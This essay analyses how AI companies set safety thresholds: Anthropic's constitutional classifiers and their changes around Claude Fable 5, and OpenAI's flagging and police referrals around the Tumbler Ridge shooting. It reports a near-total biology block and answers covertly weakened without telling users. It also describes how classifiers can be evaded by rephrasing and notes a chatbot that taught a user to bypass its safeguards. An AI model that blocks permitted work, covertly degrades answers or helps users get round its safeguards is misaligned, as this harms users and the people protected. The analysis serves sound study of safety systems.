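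Earlier interview research found a similar distance between the people who make the rules and those who apply them. In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick described three tiers of moderators at Facebook: ordinary reviewers, supervisors who took harder cases, and, at the top, lawyers and policy staff. Robyn Caplan's *Content or Context Moderation?* (2018), which drew on interviews with representatives of ten platforms, found that at the largest companies, tens of thousands of workers enforced rules that a separate policy team had written. For *Behind the Screen* (2019), Sarah Roberts interviewed many such workers, including contractors with little influence over policy.

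In that arrangement, the reviewers who see the most mistakes have the least power to change a threshold. The people who can change it learn about mistakes mainly from statistics, journalists and politicians. That would help explain why Meta lowered its thresholds during a crisis over violent content and raised them during a dispute over censorship, although the company had real problems to address both times. These three studies are mainly about written rules and human reviewers, and contain little about how anyone picks a threshold such as 40%. None covers an AI developer, so they are only indirect evidence about companies such as Anthropic, which narrowed some of its classifiers after users complained.

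## Anthropic's misuse classifiers, from research paper to product

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, runs misuse classifiers to stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or break into computer systems. A false positive can deny a doctor or a programmer an answer from the company's best model, and a false negative could let someone use Claude to prepare an attack that kills many people. Anthropic first described these classifiers in research publications. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, and over the next two months it tightened some and loosened others.

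### How a written constitution becomes a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that the company's Safeguards Research Team developed for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. For example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

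The researchers then use Claude to write many sample requests and answers for every category in the constitution. They vary the samples, for instance by translating them into other languages, and train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The training data also include a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor, to make the classifiers less likely to block ordinary questions.

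The constitution therefore sets the classifiers' scope, and someone with no technical training could edit it. But an edit has no effect until researchers generate new examples, then retrain and retest the classifiers.

The first prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use. An improved version blocked more than 95% of 10,000 artificial attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. In a random sample of 5,000 real user conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

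### Two stages instead of one

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a design that uses less compute. A probe screens every exchange using Claude's internal activity. If it flags one, a larger classifier examines the request and the answer together, and the system combines the probe's and classifier's results to decide whether to refuse.

Let $f_1$ be the share of harmless exchanges that the probe flags, and $f_2$ the share of those that the second stage refuses. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the same shares for harmful exchanges, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the cost of running each stage on one exchange. Since nearly all traffic is harmless,

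$$\text{false-positive rate} = f_1 f_2, \qquad \text{recall} = r_1 r_2, \qquad \text{extra computation} \approx c_1 + f_1 c_2.$$

If the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage refuses 1% of those, the false-positive rate is 0.05%. If the probe uses almost no compute and the second stage adds 20% to the compute for each exchange it checks, running the second stage on 5% of the traffic adds 1% overall. These inputs are invented, but the totals match the ones Anthropic reported.

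The probe can have a low cut-off because wrongly flagging an exchange at that stage uses some computing time and no user notices. This also creates a risk after a handover, because a manager who wanted to save money could raise the cut-off so that fewer exchanges reached the second stage. Recall would fall, but so would refusals, so users would have no reason to complain.

| | 2025 version | January 2026 version |
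|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Traffic used to measure refusals | 5,000 conversations | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1%, on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals. The true improvement could be larger or smaller, because the two figures it compares come from different models' traffic and the first is very imprecise.

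False positives are much easier to measure on live traffic than false negatives. When harm is rare, almost every flag is wrong, so a company can estimate its false-positive rate from the refusals in its logs. To measure recall, the company would have to find the harmful exchanges its classifier missed among millions of harmless ones. Test attacks are a partial substitute, but they measure recall only for the kinds of attack the testers tried.

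### A launch with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has extra classifiers but is otherwise the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says these classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. The company judged that the model could not replace most world-class weapons experts but could probably speed up a well-resourced team of them.

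The biology classifier blocked far more than queries about weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". It expected many false positives and accepted them because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The system card also says Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

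January's refusal rate of 0.05% was therefore a poor guide to what Fable 5's users would experience. Anthropic said at the launch that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main set of tests. These numbers are not directly comparable, since a session can contain many exchanges and a set of tests may contain a much larger share of difficult science than everyday traffic. Still, the classifiers' scope had grown from a few weapons topics to whole subjects, and no improvement in technique could have kept false positives at the earlier level.

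Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason for the false positives, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This follows the cost rule for cases where a miss could be catastrophic. A fallback also helps justify a low cut-off, because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer from a capable model.

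But that justification applied only to some users. In Claude's apps, a flagged request went automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got no answer unless they had set up a fallback. A false positive was therefore worse for developers, and a cut-off that suited the apps was probably too low for them.

Users soon complained. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that harmless requests set off the classifiers and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The blocks became a running joke, and one observer wrote that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

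### Limits that users could not see

The classifier for AI development drew a different kind of complaint, because Anthropic had designed it so that users would not know when it triggered. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with building frontier AI models, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by modifying the prompt. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

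An effect that is small on average can be large for a few customers. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably sent more, so the share was probably lower, but an AI laboratory could still have run into the limits often.

Goldman (2026) describes the reaction in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

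Anthropic yielded to criticism within two days of the launch. ClaudeDevs explained on 11 June, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the change would produce more false positives.

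The reason for the warning is that a visible fallback lets users see which requests triggered the classifier, so they can rephrase a request until it passes. To keep the classifier effective, Anthropic has to block a wider range of similar requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden limit doesn't give users this feedback, so it can be narrower.

That is a real advantage, but hidden limits also remove a check on the classifier. Anthropic said the hidden limits allowed "very few false positives", but nobody outside the company could have tested this. A researcher who received a weakened answer might have blamed the model or the wording of the question, so complaints would have stayed low whether or not the classifier was accurate. Visible limits may produce more false positives, but users can report them.

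This classifier also raises a question about motives that the biology classifier does not. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack proper safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, considers it legitimate for the company not to want others to build frontier models with Fable 5, but notes that the reason may be partly competitive. If a wrongly flagged user works for a rival, Anthropic may lose little from the mistake or even gain from it. A company in that position will tend to prefer a lower cut-off than is best for society. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its cut-off this way, and its low estimate of affected traffic suggests that it tried to keep the scope narrow. Still, the backlash made false positives more damaging to the company than they had been two days earlier.

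### A stricter cyber classifier after government action

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

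Anthropic did not consider this miss dangerous. It said the researchers had reached only the safety margin, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. But it worked with the government to train a new cyber classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

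Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. By the company's own account, programmers therefore put up with more false positives so that the classifier could block something that posed little danger.

This looks like the situation of a manager who bears the full consequences of a publicised miss but is hardly affected by most false positives. A miss that did little harm to the public had kept Anthropic's best product off the market for more than two weeks. However, the government may have known of risks that Anthropic underestimated, or the company may simply have accepted the classifier as a condition of returning to the market. According to Anthropic, government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong,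 which makes it harder to argue that the old ones had been inadequate.

### What the August revision changed

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose.

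In Anthropic's tests, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or help them study biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so the company said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

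In its announcement, Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The announcement also shows that Anthropic moved the classifier's boundary to allow many requests that used to fall within the safety margin, accepting a little more risk in return for fewer false positives. The 85% figure combines the effects of both changes.

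The text of the announcement gives no false-negative rate, and the drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier caused 100,000 biology fallbacks, ten of which involved harmful requests. If the new one causes 15,000, that is an 85% reduction whether it catches all ten harmful requests or none. If it catches none, the revision removed about 8,500 false positives for each additional miss. That would be a bad trade if a miss could lead to a biological attack. Anthropic could settle this by running both classifiers on the same set of harmful and harmless requests and publishing how many harmful ones each caught.

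The count of false positives also depends on the constitution. Anthropic has placed dual-use virology within the classifier's scope, so a vaccine researcher who asks a legitimate virology question still gets a fallback. The researcher would probably call this a false positive, but by the company's definition the classifier worked correctly.

Other changes affected users without altering the biology classifier. Flagged biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, so each remaining false positive did less harm. Anthropic later put a similar classifier on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. People who had chosen a model below Fable 5 then also faced biology fallbacks.

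Some false positives also began to cost users money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the company charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before Claude has produced any output. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and Anthropic says these classifiers had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage, which implies that the cyber classifier still makes more mistakes. The help page also warns that files, search results and other material can trigger a classifier, so users may be charged for a block caused by something they didn't type.

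### Eleven months without the classifiers

On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that before Fable 5's launch, its biology classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors test Claude and rate its answers. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, this gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

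The cause was a setting for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers saw none of this traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people whom the classifiers exist to stop. During those eleven months, Anthropic published its refusal rate of 0.05%, but that figure covered a different population and could not have shown that recall among contractors was zero.

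Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors testing the safeguards, leaving 62. The result suggests that serious misuse was rare, though a flag does not prove misuse and the search may have missed some cases.

Unlike Michigan's nurses, who complained about too many sepsis alerts, contractors had no reason to report that Claude was refusing too few requests, and most would not have known that a classifier was supposed to be running. Anthropic could have caught the fault sooner by regularly sending a few test requests through every route to the model and checking that the classifiers blocked them.

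### Appeals, trusted accounts and verified access

In child-welfare offices and courts, staff can override the tool in individual cases. Nobody at Anthropic can review each Fable 5 fallback while the user waits. The company instead has several organised forms of override that work before or after the flag.

Users can report a mistaken fallback through a feedback button, and developers can submit an appeal form. Anthropic says these reports help it tune the classifiers, but does not promise to reverse individual decisions. These reports come almost entirely from people who want fewer blocks, because someone who gets a harmful answer has no reason to complain. A company that relied on them alone would keep loosening its classifiers. Anthropic partly corrects for this in cybersecurity, where it set up a programme in July for researchers to report ways past Fable 5's safeguards.

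Banned users have a more formal right of appeal. Anthropic reported that it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. The success rate of appeals rose from about 3% to about 11%.

That increase may have happened because Anthropic banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously, or made it easier for wrongly banned users to appeal. The figures also cover every reason for a ban, including use from an unsupported country, so they provide little evidence of any one classifier's accuracy. They don't show the total number of mistakes either, because the number of people who appealed was only about 3.5% of the number banned.

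Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when it refines the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It does not say what the signals are, but there is a good statistical reason to use them. Suppose the wording of a suspicious request multiplies the odds of harm by 10,000. If one in 100,000 requests from new accounts is harmful, the probability of harm rises to about 9%. If the rate for a long-standing research customer is one in 10 million, it rises only to 0.1%. A 1% cut-off would block the request from the new account and allow an identical one from the research customer.

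The disadvantage is that newcomers get worse service for reasons they cannot see or contest, and trusted accounts become more valuable to steal. Meta's cross-check list created a similar inequality by letting listed accounts post hostage videos that other users could not.

Verified access goes further by approving a person or organisation in advance to use a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, compares the cyber program to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards for vetted users.

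These programmes suit dual-use requests because staff often cannot tell from a request's text whether the person asking is developing a vaccine or a weapon. Checking an applicant's employer and purpose gives them evidence that a classifier cannot get from the request. But a single approval covers every later request within the programme, so a mistake about one applicant could let through many harmful exchanges. An Allegheny County supervisor, by contrast, has to justify each override of the high-risk default separately.

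Access also depends on who can get verified. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the life sciences programme as invite-only in September, while Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 says organisations can apply. Either arrangement favours established laboratories over students and independent researchers, who may have equally legitimate questions. The more Anthropic relies on verification, the less pressure it will feel to reduce false positives for everyone else, because the customers with the most to lose will no longer be affected.

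### Who decides at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's publications, the Safeguards Research Team developed the original method, and a Safeguards Team designs and runs the systems that detect violations of the company's usage policy. A Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about how a new model's abilities affect the company's risk assessment. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

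None of these statements identifies who approved the near-total block on biology, who has final authority over the constitution, or who sets the cut-offs. The Responsible Scaling Officer's decision about risk may limit those choices without fully determining them. It is also unclear what happens when researchers and policy staff disagree.

The similar team names suggest that the people who build the classifiers work closely with those who run them, but this is only an inference. If so, Anthropic never had a clean handover like the one between Epic and a hospital. Researchers would hear complaints and feel commercial pressure themselves, and they could respond by retraining the classifier instead of only adjusting its cut-off. They would also be less independent of the business when reporting how well the classifier worked.

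Anthropic itself linked two of the changes to Fable 5, the visible limits and the new cyber classifier, to the criticism and the government's action respectively, so those explanations are well supported. The link between users' complaints and the August revision is weaker, because Anthropic had said at the launch that it would narrow the biology safeguards as soon as possible. The complaints may have affected the timing or the details more than the decision.

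### Changing the scope without retraining

The August revision took weeks because Anthropic had to turn a new constitution into a new classifier. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that remove this step and that anyone can download and run. The operator supplies a written policy and the content to judge, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks that policy. If policy staff rewrite a rule, the new rule can apply to the next item.

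OpenAI uses a similar system internally. It said in its announcement that it often starts with stricter policies when it launches a new model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Anthropic did much the same with biology, but needed a round of retraining.

Classifiers that work directly from a policy are more flexible, but OpenAI acknowledged that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Reasoning about every item is also slow and takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that needs it. In some launches, safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of the company's total computing power. The smaller classifiers still limit what policy staff can change, because a new rule has no effect on content that never reaches the reasoning model.

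This kind of tool gives policy staff direct control over scope, which they would otherwise share with the researchers who retrain the classifier. That could speed up corrections after legitimate complaints, but it could also let a manager widen a category on the day of a scandal, before anyone has measured how many harmless users the new wording will affect.

Researchers normally test a classifier after retraining it. Changing the policy in gpt-oss-safeguard requires no retraining, so an operator has to make a deliberate effort to test each edit. A few changed words can alter decisions on cases the writer never considered, and accuracy figures for the old policy may not hold for the new one. Staff could guard against this by running a fixed set of difficult examples before and after each edit and having someone read every case where the decision changed.

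## OpenAI's violence flags and the decision to call the police

OpenAI looks for ChatGPT users who may be planning to hurt someone. Software flags their accounts, employees read the conversations, and in rare cases the company contacts the police. A false positive can send officers to the home of someone who was only writing a crime novel. That is far worse than what happens to a wrongly flagged user of Claude Fable 5, who gets an answer from an older model. A false negative can leave someone free to carry out an attack.

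In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people. OpenAI's software had flagged her account, so the dispute is mainly about what people at the company decided next.

### A threshold at every step

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April 2026.

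| Step | Who or what decides | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other software | Signs of a possible violation or harmful activity | A person reviews the account or conversation |
| Ban | Trained reviewers | The user committed a "bannable offense" under the usage policies | The user loses access |
| Investigation | Staff using structured criteria | Signs of potentially serious harm in the real world | A fuller assessment of the risk |
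| Referral | Staff, with mental-health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI notifies the police |

Reviewers decide whether to ban a user by judging whether the user broke a rule, which they can usually tell from the conversation. To decide whether to refer someone to the police, staff have to predict what that person will do, and the conversation is only part of the evidence. Someone who writes gory threats to see how ChatGPT reacts may deserve a ban but pose no danger. A user who calmly asks when a school's pupils have lunch may be dangerous without having broken any rule. OpenAI could therefore ban many more people for violent content without referring anyone new.

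A dangerous user's case reaches the police only if it passes every step, so the misses accumulate, as they do in Anthropic's two-stage classifier. In a hypothetical example, if the software flags 90% of dangerous users, reviewers send 80% of those for investigation, and staff refer 25% of those they investigate to the police, the company reports 18% of dangerous users. Raising the software's share to 99% increases the total only to 19.8%, while doubling the share that staff refer increases it to 36%. A company can therefore have an excellent classifier and still report few of the people it flags.

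### From the flag to the attack

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. That article summarises The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), in which OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral.

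OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The company says the conversations broke its rules but did not meet the higher threshold for a police referral. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, later wrote to Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister responsible for AI, that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

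Van Rootselaar then opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not detect her. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home. She also killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after it learned of the attack, and found the second account only after her name became public.

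The second account shows a weakness in using bans to prevent violence. A banned user who returns under another account regains the tool and escapes the attention of the people who read the first account. O'Leary does not say whether the second account ever triggered a violence flag. If it did, reviewers may have judged the new conversations without knowing about the old ones.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

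Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and O'Leary sent the letter two days later. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user who is about to attack may never mention the target, means and timing. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

OpenAI's public rule for contacting the police shows threshold drift that appears in no software setting. In 2025, the rule was that the company "may refer" a case involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Futurism quotes it. By April 2026, the company said it does notify the police when there is an imminent and credible *risk* of harm. A risk is a weaker condition than a threat, and the later wording leaves out "serious physical". These are public summaries and the internal rules may differ, but O'Leary's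 statement about the Tumbler Ridge account supports the same reading.

That statement is less useful as evidence of how well the new criteria work, because everyone who applies them to this account knows what its owner did. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations with other banned users' conversations and give them all to reviewers who did not know which user had become violent.

Writing 16 days after the attack, O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so that work must have started before the shooting and long before the public knew about the banned account. This makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's lower threshold to the attack. However, O'Leary gives no exact date for the more flexible wording, so OpenAI may have finished some of it after the shooting.

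An internal disagreement is one possible explanation for the earlier changes. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the Journal reported that staff had pushed at a meeting for OpenAI to alert the authorities more often, while its legal team argued for users' privacy. If the staff who wanted more referrals gradually won that argument, the threshold would have fallen without any public scandal.

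Other promises in the letter are easier to connect to the attack. OpenAI agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police at the ministers' request, and it promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. It also committed to "periodically assessing the thresholds" that its software uses to detect possible violence. A lower threshold would not have changed what happened in June 2025, because the software had already flagged the account, but it might have helped with the second account. Outsiders cannot check whether the thresholds have changed, because OpenAI has published no numbers like those that emerged for Meta's crisis thresholds.

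The company's explanation of the new criteria also has a gap, because O'Leary does not mention any review of old bans. If the criteria were in force before 10 February and would have covered this account, staff could have found it through such a review. A new threshold normally applies only to new cases unless someone decides to reopen old ones, and old cases involving violence may include people who are still dangerous.

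### What the lawsuits allege and what OpenAI admits

In April 2026, the families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. They accused the company of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. That month, Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police.

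Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their new allegations that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the RCMP. The plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision.

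Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said he oversees the investigators and the legal department himself, and he denied that politics or public relations had played any role. His statement answers the allegation about Lehane but does not settle whether the investigators recommended a referral and someone else turned them down, as the Journal had reported in February.

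British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, but it bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. The lawsuit and the Journal's report are therefore not independent evidence that this happened.

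OpenAI admits that its software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and the company considered a referral but banned the user without telling the police. In the 2026 column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon points out that none of this establishes legal liability. Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who made the final decision, or whether a report would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's main defence, that the case fell below its referral threshold, is also incomplete because the company set that threshold itself, and the law could still require it to report such a case.

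The conversations would help to settle the first of these points, but British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI refused to share them with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner asked for information in February and issued a formal order in September. OpenAI was contesting that order in court by 30 October (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

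An American journalist did publish some of the conversations in September. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports the journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. This finding matters most for the plaintiffs' other main argument, that ChatGPT was a defective product that reinforced a user's violent thoughts. It is less informative about whether an attack looked imminent to the staff who reviewed the account in June 2025.

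### From a few dozen referrals a year to hundreds

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The only earlier figure comes from the Journal, which reported that the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. At the new pace it would refer more than 800 a year, 27 to 53 times the earlier figure.

Growth in the number of users can't explain most of that increase. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users in February, and 27 times as many would be several billion people. Users may have talked about violence more, the software may have found more of it, staff may have referred a larger share of what they read, or the two figures may count different things. The looser criteria make it likely that staff referred a larger share, but OpenAI has not published the numbers of flags, reviews and bans needed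 to tell these explanations apart.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company also gave no breakdown by country or type of threat and no count of arrests or charges. The referral total does not appear on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which gives exact counts for other kinds of disclosure. In the first half of 2026, for example, governments made 28 emergency requests for user data, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not said which figures it will include.

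OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reports that the alleged motive was to avoid paying child support, and that the information went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

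The other report was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* probably describes the same case. The man in that article told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym and shoot her if she rejected him. He had bought three guns and sent her photographs of them. After OpenAI reported him to the FBI, he pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking under a deal that kept him out of prison.

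The Florida case looks like a correct referral, although the woman already had threatening messages that she could have taken to the police herself. The Brazilian referral may be correct too, but no court has convicted the man. OpenAI chose these two examples from more than 200, so they provide almost no information about precision. Even a complete list of outcomes would be hard to interpret, because a police visit may prevent the violence that would have confirmed the prediction.

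### The cost of a mistaken referral and of a missed one

Elkan's cost rule needs one extra term here, because a referral does not always work. Let $p$ be the probability that a user will attack someone if nobody intervenes, $e$ the chance that a referral would prevent the attack, $H$ the harm of the attack, and $D$ the harm of referring someone who was never going to attack. A referral does more good than harm when

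$$p\,e\,H > (1-p)\,D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{D}{D+eH}.$$

If an attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a mistaken referral and the police would always prevent it, a referral is justified when the chance of an attack is above 0.01%. That threshold rises to 0.1% if the police would prevent only one attack in ten, and to about 1% if they would prevent one in a hundred. The dispute about whether a call to the police would have saved lives in Tumbler Ridge therefore matters for future referrals as well as for the lawsuits. The police would have received the tip eight months before the attack, and the person might have seemed calm by the time they arrived.

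All three thresholds are much lower than the phrase "imminent and credible" suggests. A company that referred every user with a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming violent would be wrong 999 times for each attacker it reported. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those 999 people. A short conversation with a police officer might do little harm, but the Brazilian suspect was detained for 54 days, and armed officers who expect a killer can hurt someone by mistake.

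The increase in OpenAI's own figures, from 30 referrals a year to 800, means 770 more people referred to the police each year. Suppose that one in 100 of them would otherwise have attacked someone and that the police stop half of those attacks. The extra referrals would then prevent about four attacks a year and send the police more than 760 harmless people, or roughly 200 for each attack prevented. Nobody outside OpenAI and the police knows whether one in 100 is close to the true rate.

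The formula also omits some of the harm to people whom OpenAI never refers. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop discussing them with ChatGPT after learning that the company can call the police, and may not discuss them with anyone else. Very many weak tips would also make each one less useful, because the police would have less time to follow it up. $e$ would therefore fall as referrals rise, and the right threshold would go up again.

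Futurism raised a further objection, that people could abuse the system for swatting, in which someone invents an emergency to send armed police to another person's home. A swatter could pose as the victim and type threats into ChatGPT. Looser criteria make this easier, because the swatter no longer has to invent a convincing target, weapon and date.

OpenAI made part of this argument itself. After the attack, a spokesperson said that the company had to weigh privacy and that referring users to police too quickly could cause unintended harm, according to WFMD, an American radio station. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm representing the plaintiffs, asks whether the company's policies had accounted for the risk of not reporting, "or only the risk of over-reporting". The firm has an obvious interest in the answer, but the question is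 a good one. OpenAI has not published how it weighs these two risks or how likely an attack must be to count as "credible".

### Why it can be safer not to look

If OpenAI had never examined the June 2025 conversations, the same eight people could have died, but the company would have been harder to blame. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that a lawsuit filed in March accused OpenAI of having "specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning of a mass casualty event". The flag, the review, the staff debate and the ban are all evidence for that claim. Jeong describes this as a paradox, since a company that screens conversations may carry a heavier responsibility than one that does not.

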